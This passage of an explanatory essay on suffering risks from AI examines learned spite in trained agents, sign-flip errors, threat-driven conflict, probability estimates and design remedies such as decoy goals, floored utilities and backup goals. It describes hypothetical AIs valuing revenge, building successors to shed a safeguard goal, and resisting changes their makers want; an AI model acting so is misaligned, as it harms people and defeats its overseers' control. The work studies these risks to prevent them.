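Religious belief could discourage such a project as well as inspire it. Christianity and Islam both teach that judgement belongs to God, and most believers would regard a man-made hell as blasphemous. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports no known case of a serious theologian arguing for one. The religious risk comes from fanatics who misread their religion, or perhaps from an AI so sycophantic that it makes a believer's expectations come true. Officially atheist governments have also run torture systems, so the desire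 to punish enemies doesn't depend on religion.

### Spite learned in training

An AI might also acquire a wish to harm others without anyone intending it. Macé and colleagues define a spiteful agent as one that, at least under some conditions, wants to frustrate other agents' preferences for its own sake. Such an AI's goal could look like this:

U = S − kV

A spiteful AI's goal can be written as S − kV, where S is what the AI wants for itself, V is what someone else wants, and k is the strength of its spite. Training put the minus sign there because it led to higher scores, not because a bit flipped at random.

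An AI could learn to harm others if developers keep whichever AI does best against its rivals. Suppose an AI has one opponent and can either gain 1 point or take 3 points from that opponent. If developers select for the highest score, the AI learns to gain the point, but if they select for the largest lead, it learns to harm its opponent, because that improves its lead by 3 instead of 1. With 100 opponents, the incentive to harm is weaker, because harming one does little to help the AI beat the other 99.

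Spite can also help an AI bargain. Rivals who know it wants revenge may offer it better terms because they expect it to fight even at a loss. An AI could also copy spite from people who retaliate even when retaliating doesn't benefit them.

Training might fail to correct excessive revenge because nothing provokes it during training. Suppose several AIs learn to cooperate because each would punish any betrayal forever. If none betrays another during training, none carries out the punishment, so training does not select for a milder one. After release, a single misunderstanding could trigger the permanent punishment.

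Even moderate spite makes agreement harder. In the dispute over 100 units, each AI could accept any share between 40 and 60. If each also counts every unit its rival gets as a loss of one unit to itself, a war that gives each of them an expected 40 units is worth 0 to both, and so is an even split. Any other split is worth less than 0 to one of them, so the range of acceptable deals shrinks from 20 units to a single point. If spite were slightly stronger, no deal would be acceptable to both.

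Human behaviour provides some evidence about how spite develops. Macé and colleagues note that people rarely have a general wish to harm others even at great harm to themselves, while the wish to punish wrongdoers is found everywhere. Revenge probably evolved because it deters attacks. But a 2019 review they cite found that people don't consciously consider deterrence when they take revenge, and sometimes take it in ways that wouldn't deter anyone. A trained AI might similarly come to value punishment for its own sake.

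Developers could reduce the risk by scoring AIs on absolute performance, removing vengeful behaviour from training data and testing for it. Macé and colleagues aren't confident that this would work on an AI whose goals had already gone wrong in other ways, because nobody can yet predict how features of training shape an AI's final goals. A less spiteful AI might also get worse deals from ruthless rivals, though they expect this effect to be small. Fine-tuning has made some language models behave maliciously, but that isn't evidence of a lasting wish to harm anyone.

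### How many people want hell?

All these causes compete with a much more common wish for good outcomes. In his blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), Shulman guesses that the best hardware would produce as much pleasure as pain per joule. If he is right, the balance of pleasure and pain depends on how much energy people or AIs devote to each.

If 10 per cent of the universe's resources go to making happy minds and 0.01 per cent to making suffering ones, then on Shulman's assumption there is 1,000 times as much pleasure as pain.

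Shulman supports the symmetry with evidence such as the choices people and animals make and the number of neurons involved. Knutsson doesn't see how such evidence could settle the matter, and compares it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. He also points out that hardware designed to maximize total pain need not produce the most intense pain, since it might spread the pain over many beings who each suffer mildly. We therefore can't infer from the symmetry how bad the worst experiences would be.

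People also disagree about how to judge the world in the example. If pleasure and pain count equally, it is far better than an empty world. But *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* would accept a second of extreme suffering only in return for about ten years of extreme bliss, a ratio of roughly 1 to 300 million. By that standard, pleasure 1,000 times as great as the pain would fall far short of making up for it. The paper admits that this ratio changes a lot from one imagined scenario to another.

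Sotala and Gloor argue that nearly all plausible value systems would want to avoid vast suffering, although some would accept it in exchange for even more happiness. This shared aversion should protect the world from sadists, because many people would cooperate to stop them. It gives much less protection from threats, which are more effective the more people hate the threatened outcome. The survey on punishment also suggests that opposition to hell is weaker when the victims supposedly deserve it.

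### An estimate of 0.1 to 10 per cent

The 2023 post puts the chance of vast suffering between now and shortly after the arrival of superintelligent AI at 0.1 to 10 per cent. It starts with a chance of about 90 per cent that several powerful AIs will emerge at around the same time, because progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had been fairly slow. The second figure is a guess that vast suffering is 1 to 10 per cent as likely as that, since a single failure to coordinate could start a war. Multiplying the two gives 0.9 to 9 per cent, which the post widens slightly at the top and a lot at the bottom.

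The 90 per cent has little effect on the answer. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus have put the chance of several competing AIs at 74 per cent, and using that figure instead would give 0.7 to 7 per cent. The answer depends almost entirely on the guess of 1 to 10 per cent, and the author calls a similar figure elsewhere in the discussion a "wild guess".

That guess also covers several steps. A serious conflict has to occur, one side has to care about suffering, the other has to threaten or intend to cause it, and the suffering has to happen on a vast scale. If each step has a 50 per cent chance, given the steps before it, the chance of all four is about 6 per cent. With 30 per cent for each it is 0.8 per cent, and with 10 per cent it is 1 in 10,000.

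On the other hand, the calculation leaves out vast suffering caused by a single cruel ruler or a regime that believes in eternal punishment, which doesn't require several competing AIs. The estimate also concerns outcomes much milder than a universe filled with torment, so it isn't directly comparable with those for sign errors. Even so, its lower end is about 30 times the 1 in 30,000 that one participant in the 2020 discussion settled on for a catastrophe caused by a bug.

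## Does closeness to hell matter if the probability is small?

How much a designer should give up to avoid a hell depends on how likely it is, but also on how bad it would be, what would happen otherwise, and how the designer weighs suffering against happiness.

### When concern for suffering backfires

In his essay on near misses at Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes conditions under which an AI that cares about suffering would do more harm than good. Let 1 stand for the most suffering that anyone could create, and suppose that the future will contain a millionth of that by default. The best the AI could do is prevent it all, a gain of 0.000001. But if a sign flip makes the AI create as much suffering as possible, the loss is almost 1. If the probability of a sign flip is p, the expected amount of suffering is

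p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Without the AI's concern, it would be 0.000001. The concern is therefore harmful in expectation if p is more than one in a million.

Tomasik chose the millionth for illustration and assumed that the flipped AI would reach the maximum. More generally, if the default future contains d and the flipped AI creates m, the concern is harmful when p is greater than d/m.

| Suffering by default (d) | Suffering after a sign flip (m) | Concern is harmful if p exceeds |
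|---|---|---|
| One billionth | 1 | 1 in a billion |
| One millionth | 1 | 1 in a million |
| One millionth | One thousandth | 1 in 1,000 |
| One thousandth | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One thousandth | One tenth | 1 in 100 |

The estimate of 1 in 30,000 from the 2020 discussion of bugs is about 30 times the threshold in the second row and about a thirtieth of the threshold in the third. The default amount of suffering may also be higher than Tomasik assumes, because an AI with no concern for it might use workers or simulations that suffer.

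The calculation comes out against concern for suffering because there is little suffering compared with how much is possible. A goal of maximising something rare doesn't have this problem. If a paperclip maximiser became a paperclip minimiser, the universe would lose only the few paperclips it would have contained anyway.

Someone who also values happiness has much more to gain from an AI with good values. Let heaven be worth 1, an empty world 0 and hell −s. Suppose that giving an AI the goal V raises the chance of heaven by 10 percentage points and the chance of hell by p, and makes an empty world less likely by the same total amount. Giving it V is worthwhile if 0.1 is greater than p × s. If hell is as bad as heaven is good, p would have to exceed 10 per cent for this to be a mistake. The threshold falls to 1 in 10,000 if hell is 1,000 times as bad, and to about 1 in 3 billion at the ratio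 of 300 million to one in *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*

Even people who treat pleasure and pain alike have some reason to think that s is greater than 1. *AI alignment researchers may have a comparative advantage in reducing s-risks* (s-risks are risks of suffering on a vast scale) argues that more bad things fit into a dystopia than good things into a utopia. Many people want freedom and contact with reality, and the opposites of these are easier to create and combine.

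Tomasik has no settled view on the calculation, but he suspects that concern about suffering does good, at least among people who might research these problems. He is less sure about building that concern into an AI. His example of concern that backfires is the Buddhist custom of buying captive animals to set them free. Hunters now trap birds to sell to these buyers, and sometimes catch the same birds again. This trade wouldn't exist without compassion for animals, but Tomasik presumes that compassion still prevents more suffering than it causes.

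### Is this a Pascal's mugging?

In the thought experiment philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger claims to be God and threatens to torture an unimaginable number of people unless you hand over $5. If you multiply the number of victims by any ordinary small probability, you should pay. Most people think this reasoning is flawed, and some think worries about sign flips have the same flaw.

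The participant with the lowest estimate in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* made this objection. They would give the mugger's claim a probability of about one in a million, because hardly anyone could make a million statements of that kind and be wrong about only one, but they still wouldn't pay. They likewise questioned acting on a one-in-a-million chance of hell if the only reason for the number is unease about going lower.

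Others gave three replies. First, the number had some basis, because a sign error had already happened at a major AI company. Second, part of the reason not to pay a mugger is that paying encourages more threats, and here there is no mugger. Third, the remedy would take little work, perhaps an extra hour of checking the code. The sceptic answered that they would also ignore a religion that promised infinite rewards, even though nobody is making threats in that case. The sceptic also thought that warning engineers about hell might do harm by making them take other concerns about AI less seriously.

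*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that one in a million is well within the range of probabilities that sensible people act on. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fatal crashes from engine failure happen on fewer than one in a million flights, yet pilots train for engine failure. The chance that an asteroid will destroy civilisation is about one in a million to one in 10 million per century, and most people are glad that astronomers look for dangerous asteroids. Small risks also add up. By the essay's rough estimate, crossing a road without looking has an 8 in a million chance of causing an injury, so someone who did it every day for 60 years would have about a 16 per cent chance of being hurt.

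But these numbers come from long records. One commenter on the essay suggests that even a one-in-a-trillion probability is a good basis for action if it comes from solid data, while an invented probability could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The probability of a sign flip that leads to hell could be based only partly on data. Engineers know that sign errors happen and could measure how often, but nobody has data on how often one would go uncorrected until an AI was powerful enough to build a hell.

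The objection also has more force against some decisions than others. According to *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, the probability of making a difference is what counts, not the size of the risk. Its example is God tossing a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell. The chance of hell is 50 per cent, but that gives nobody a reason to act unless they can influence the coin. An engineer whose review would catch half of all sign errors can remove half the risk. Someone who has just read about the possibility online can do almost nothing about it, so reorganising their life around it would make little sense.

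### Why a narrow target still calls for distance

People who call hell a small target usually mean that it isn't worth worrying about. Yudkowsky agrees that the target is small but draws a different conclusion.

He first argues that any AI powerful enough to save the world is only a small change away from one that destroys it, because removing its internal limits would be enough. Designers can't avoid being close to extinction, so they have to concentrate on preventing the errors that would cause it. Hell is different because an AI must pick out very particular outcomes to create it, while most simple goals lead only to extinction. Designers can therefore choose a design that isn't close to hell.

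He argues that they should do so because their own reasoning will contain mistakes, and a mistake tends to produce a design close to the intended one. If hell is among the nearby designs, only some further bad luck would be needed to end up there. That may be improbable, but the stakes justify removing even a small probability where possible.

A design's distance from hell, measured by conditional description length, is fairly good evidence that it is safe from random errors. The bound that Dingle and colleagues tested on mutations implies that such errors seldom reach a distant hell. With the default constants, a hell 100 bits away from a design has a probability of at most 1 in 10³⁰ per random error. The bound implies little about a nearby hell, so closeness is weak evidence of danger.

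Distance protects much less against someone who wants to build a hell and can supply the missing bits, or against training data that contain those bits. Designers also can't make the distance as large as they like, because getting from a design to a hell never takes many more bits than describing that hell from scratch, and the simplest hells may have fairly short descriptions.

### A decoy for a reversed AI

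Yudkowsky first considers adding a decoy, W, to the AI's goal, so that it maximises U = V + W. W gives an extremely low score to pieces of paper with a specific long number that nobody would otherwise write. The table shows how this works, using invented scores.

| Outcome | V | W | U = V + W | −U | −V + W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 | −100 |
| Empty world | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
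| Hell | −100 | 0 | −100 | 100 | 100 |
| Universe full of the papers | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 | −1,000 |

If a cosmic ray reverses U, the AI fills the universe with paper, which is no worse than paperclips. Anyone threatening the AI would also threaten to make paper instead of a hell.

The decoy works only if the error reverses all of U. If it reverses V alone, as in the last column, the AI builds a hell and avoids the papers. If it reverses W alone, an AI that would otherwise have built a heaven makes papers instead, a risk that wouldn't exist without the decoy.

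Yudkowsky rejects this version for another reason. The AI would notice that nobody has any reason to make the papers except that its own goal forbids them. The simplest way to prevent them is to build a successor without W. This makes sense under U even if the successor's goal might later change sign and lead to hell, because hell scores higher in U (−100) than a universe of papers (−1,000).

In the repaired version, W penalises something that people don't care about but that will happen at least once anyway. Deleting W would no longer prevent it, so the AI has a reason to keep W. The penalty must also be small enough that the AI spends only a little effort on preventing it and doesn't neglect V.

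The scores in the table show how large the penalty has to be. Let w be the penalty for a single natural occurrence, and p the chance that the successor's goal changes sign. If the AI keeps W, the successor prevents the natural occurrence, but a sign flip costs 1,000 points. If it deletes W, it loses w points for certain, but a sign flip costs only 100. Keeping W is better when

w + 100p > 1,000p

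which means that w must be greater than 900p. If p is one in a million, a penalty of 0.001 points is enough, which is tiny compared with the 100 points for heaven. If p is 1 in 100, the penalty has to be more than 9 points, and the AI would give up almost a tenth of heaven to prevent something harmless.

Baumann develops the same idea in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. His example is an agent that wants above all to stop anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. He doesn't think Yudkowsky's objection is fatal, because the agent could also value keeping its goals as they are. But it might then resist changes that its makers have good reasons to want. He also suggests penalising larger spheres more heavily, without limit, so that someone who has already threatened to make the sphere can raise the stakes by threatening a larger one instead of something people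 really care about.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2016, and Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea, according to CLR's research list *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. In later experiments, researchers tried to make language-model agents react to a threat to burn money as they would to a threat against the person they act for. Fine-tuning and extra software around the model achieved this more precisely than written instructions.

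### Goals that stop at zero

Baumann also discusses Robert Miles's question of whether any goal would lead to good outcomes if an AI maximised it, but not to bad outcomes if an AI minimised it.

One candidate is V with every negative score replaced by zero. Heaven still scores 100, but an empty world and hell both score 0. If the sign flips, heaven scores −100 and the other two still score 0. The reversed AI then gets its highest score by removing everything good, and the easiest way to do that is to leave nothing alive. A hell would score the same, but building one would take extra work for no extra reward. The view that only happiness counts, which Tomasik calls "positive utilitarianism", has the same advantage.

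The floor has to be at the level of an empty world. Adding 100 to every score in V also removes the negative numbers, but hell still has the lowest score, and a reversed AI would still build it. *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, which reproduces design rules from a role-playing story about an invented civilisation, recommends scores between 0 and 1 so that no outcome seems vastly worse than ordinary ones. That range alone doesn't protect against a sign flip, because hell could still have the lowest score.

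A floor also makes the AI more dangerous when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose it can choose between two plans:

- Plan A has a 50 per cent chance of heaven and a 50 per cent chance of hell.
- Plan B has a 49 per cent chance of heaven and a 51 per cent chance of an empty world.

Under V, A is worth 0 and B is worth 49, so the AI picks B. With the floor, A is worth 50 and B is still worth 49, so it picks A. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article similarly argues that an AI forced to choose between extinction and something worse wouldn't care which it got, and adds that such an AI would never grant the wish of a severely ill person who begged to die.

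Floors don't help with every near miss either. An AI that counts only happiness would still fill the universe with minds, so it could produce MisconfiguredMinds, Tomasik's scenario in which the minds are miserable. The safest goal in that case is one that only opposes suffering, because it gives the AI no reason to create minds, but a sign flip would be worse for that goal than for any other. Floors also don't prevent every threat. A comment on *Change utility, reduce extortion* points out that an extortionist could let the AI's score rise very high and then threaten to take it all away.

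Stuart Armstrong's answer to Miles, which Baumann quotes, does without a floor. Armstrong proposes choosing two excellent outcomes, scoring one 1 and the other −1, and scoring everything else 0. The AI then aims for an excellent outcome even if the sign of the score is flipped. The proposal doesn't protect against an earlier error in the part of the system that judges which outcomes are excellent.

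### Can an AI be ignorant of hell?

Yudkowsky prefers to leave the information out. He has in mind an early AI for limited tasks, which avoids affecting the world except in ways its operators have approved. Avoiding large effects in general would also keep it from causing a hell, so it wouldn't need a description of the effects people fear most. Without that description, reversing its goal, or deleting parts of the goal and then reversing it, wouldn't make the AI aim for anything worse than paperclips.

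The drawback is that early systems shouldn't try to learn everything people value, because a complete account of V also determines the worst world under V. In *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?*, MichaelStJules (2021) asked whether this makes research on value learning risky. A participant called kokotajlod, who broadly accepts Yudkowsky's principle, said yes.

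Another comment on Yudkowsky's article doubts that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they hate. To find out whether someone values being free of pain, a learner has to compare it with being in pain. Yudkowsky suggests giving death and everything worse the same label, "bad", in systems that learn from labelled examples, though he warns that simple errors might still recover V.

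The GPT-2 bug illustrates that warning well. Raters never recorded how bad the rejected texts were, but a kind of text that loses nearly every comparison still gets a very low score. To keep a reward model from learning what is worst, raters would have to decline to choose when all the answers are bad.

Today's language models can hardly be kept ignorant of cruelty, because they learn about torture from human writing before developers give them any goal. Researchers have already found directions inside them that make them act cruelly. The rules in *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* include never modelling other minds in accurate detail and learning only what the task requires. A system that learns by predicting everything people write breaks both rules. Removing all mention of cruelty from its training data would also make it worse at recognising cruelty when a user asks for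 help with it.

Developers can still control how an AI uses its knowledge. The same rules separate the part of a system that searches for plans from the part that checks them, and the checker returns only yes or no. Suppose an AI searches for an adequate way to do a task and a checker rejects harmful plans. If the checker's answer is reversed, the AI carries out a plan that happens to be harmful. If the AI instead searches for the plan with the lowest harm score and the sign of that score is reversed, it carries out the most harmful plan it can find. Both systems have the same knowledge of harm, but only the second uses its full abilities to cause it.

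Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would go further. In an interview with Wilbin, he argues for AI that has no values of its own, defers to its operators and is indifferent to being shut down. According to the interview's introduction, no AI company is working on this. A sign flip wouldn't make such an AI pursue −V, but a single instruction from a cruel operator might.

### Does better alignment bring hell closer?

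On Tomasik's curve, the risk of a near miss first rises and then falls as alignment improves, so more alignment research raises that risk only if we are still before the peak.

In the 2021 discussion that MichaelStJules started, the researcher steve2152 compared building an AI to throwing darts. The bullseye is worth a lot, some other parts of the board have large negative scores, and missing the board scores zero. If developers would otherwise miss the board, better aim could be harmful. But steve2152 expects them to hit the board anyway, because everyone wants AI to do what they intend, and obvious methods are enough to give it goals related to human ones. If so, better aim moves the dart towards the bullseye.

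MichaelStJules wasn't convinced, even if the dart always hits the board, because an AI that shares more human values may create more minds and get into more conflicts with others who care about minds. Both could add to suffering. The argument also depends on how people build AI. By steve2152's own account, an AI that secretly developed its own goals in training might want something as random as an all-white field of view, which would be off the board.

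Language models are evidence for steve2152's first claim, since training on human text and human ratings already ties their behaviour closely to what people want. That doesn't show they are past the peak, because in the earlier model with 50 features of human values, the risk kept rising until the AI got each feature right about 97 per cent of the time. Nobody can yet measure how accurate a real system's values are or which errors still allow minds to exist, and both are needed to place the system on the curve.

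Tomasik also warns that his curve leaves out every other source of suffering, so it leaves him unsure whether near misses are worse overall. A few designs close to SignFlip could be so terrible that they outweigh everything else even at a low probability, but he has no firm opinion on whether they do.

Stopping alignment research wouldn't keep us on the safe left side of the curve, because companies would go on trying to make AI do what they want. *AI alignment researchers may have a comparative advantage in reducing s-risks* gives this as one reason it is hard to tell whether more research raises or lowers the risk. According to the paper, measures aimed directly at the worst outcomes, such as Yudkowsky's principle, would probably have a larger effect. It recommends combining them with ordinary alignment research.

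The order in which researchers solve problems could also lower the peak. *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) proposes working first on the errors that would lead to the worst near misses, so that later progress is less likely to end in one. It also proposes a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main one, that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety tests. For this to work, people with different values would have to agree on the tests, and the backup would have to take over at the right time.

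A modest backup goal could also lead to suffering. Gloor points out that a paperclip maximiser has few resources to spare for simulations, since it could turn those resources into paperclips. An AI that only wants to protect a single paperclip has almost no other use for a galaxy's resources, so it could run any simulation it found even slightly useful, including ones that contain suffering. A backup goal would therefore need to limit how much the AI does as well as what it wants.
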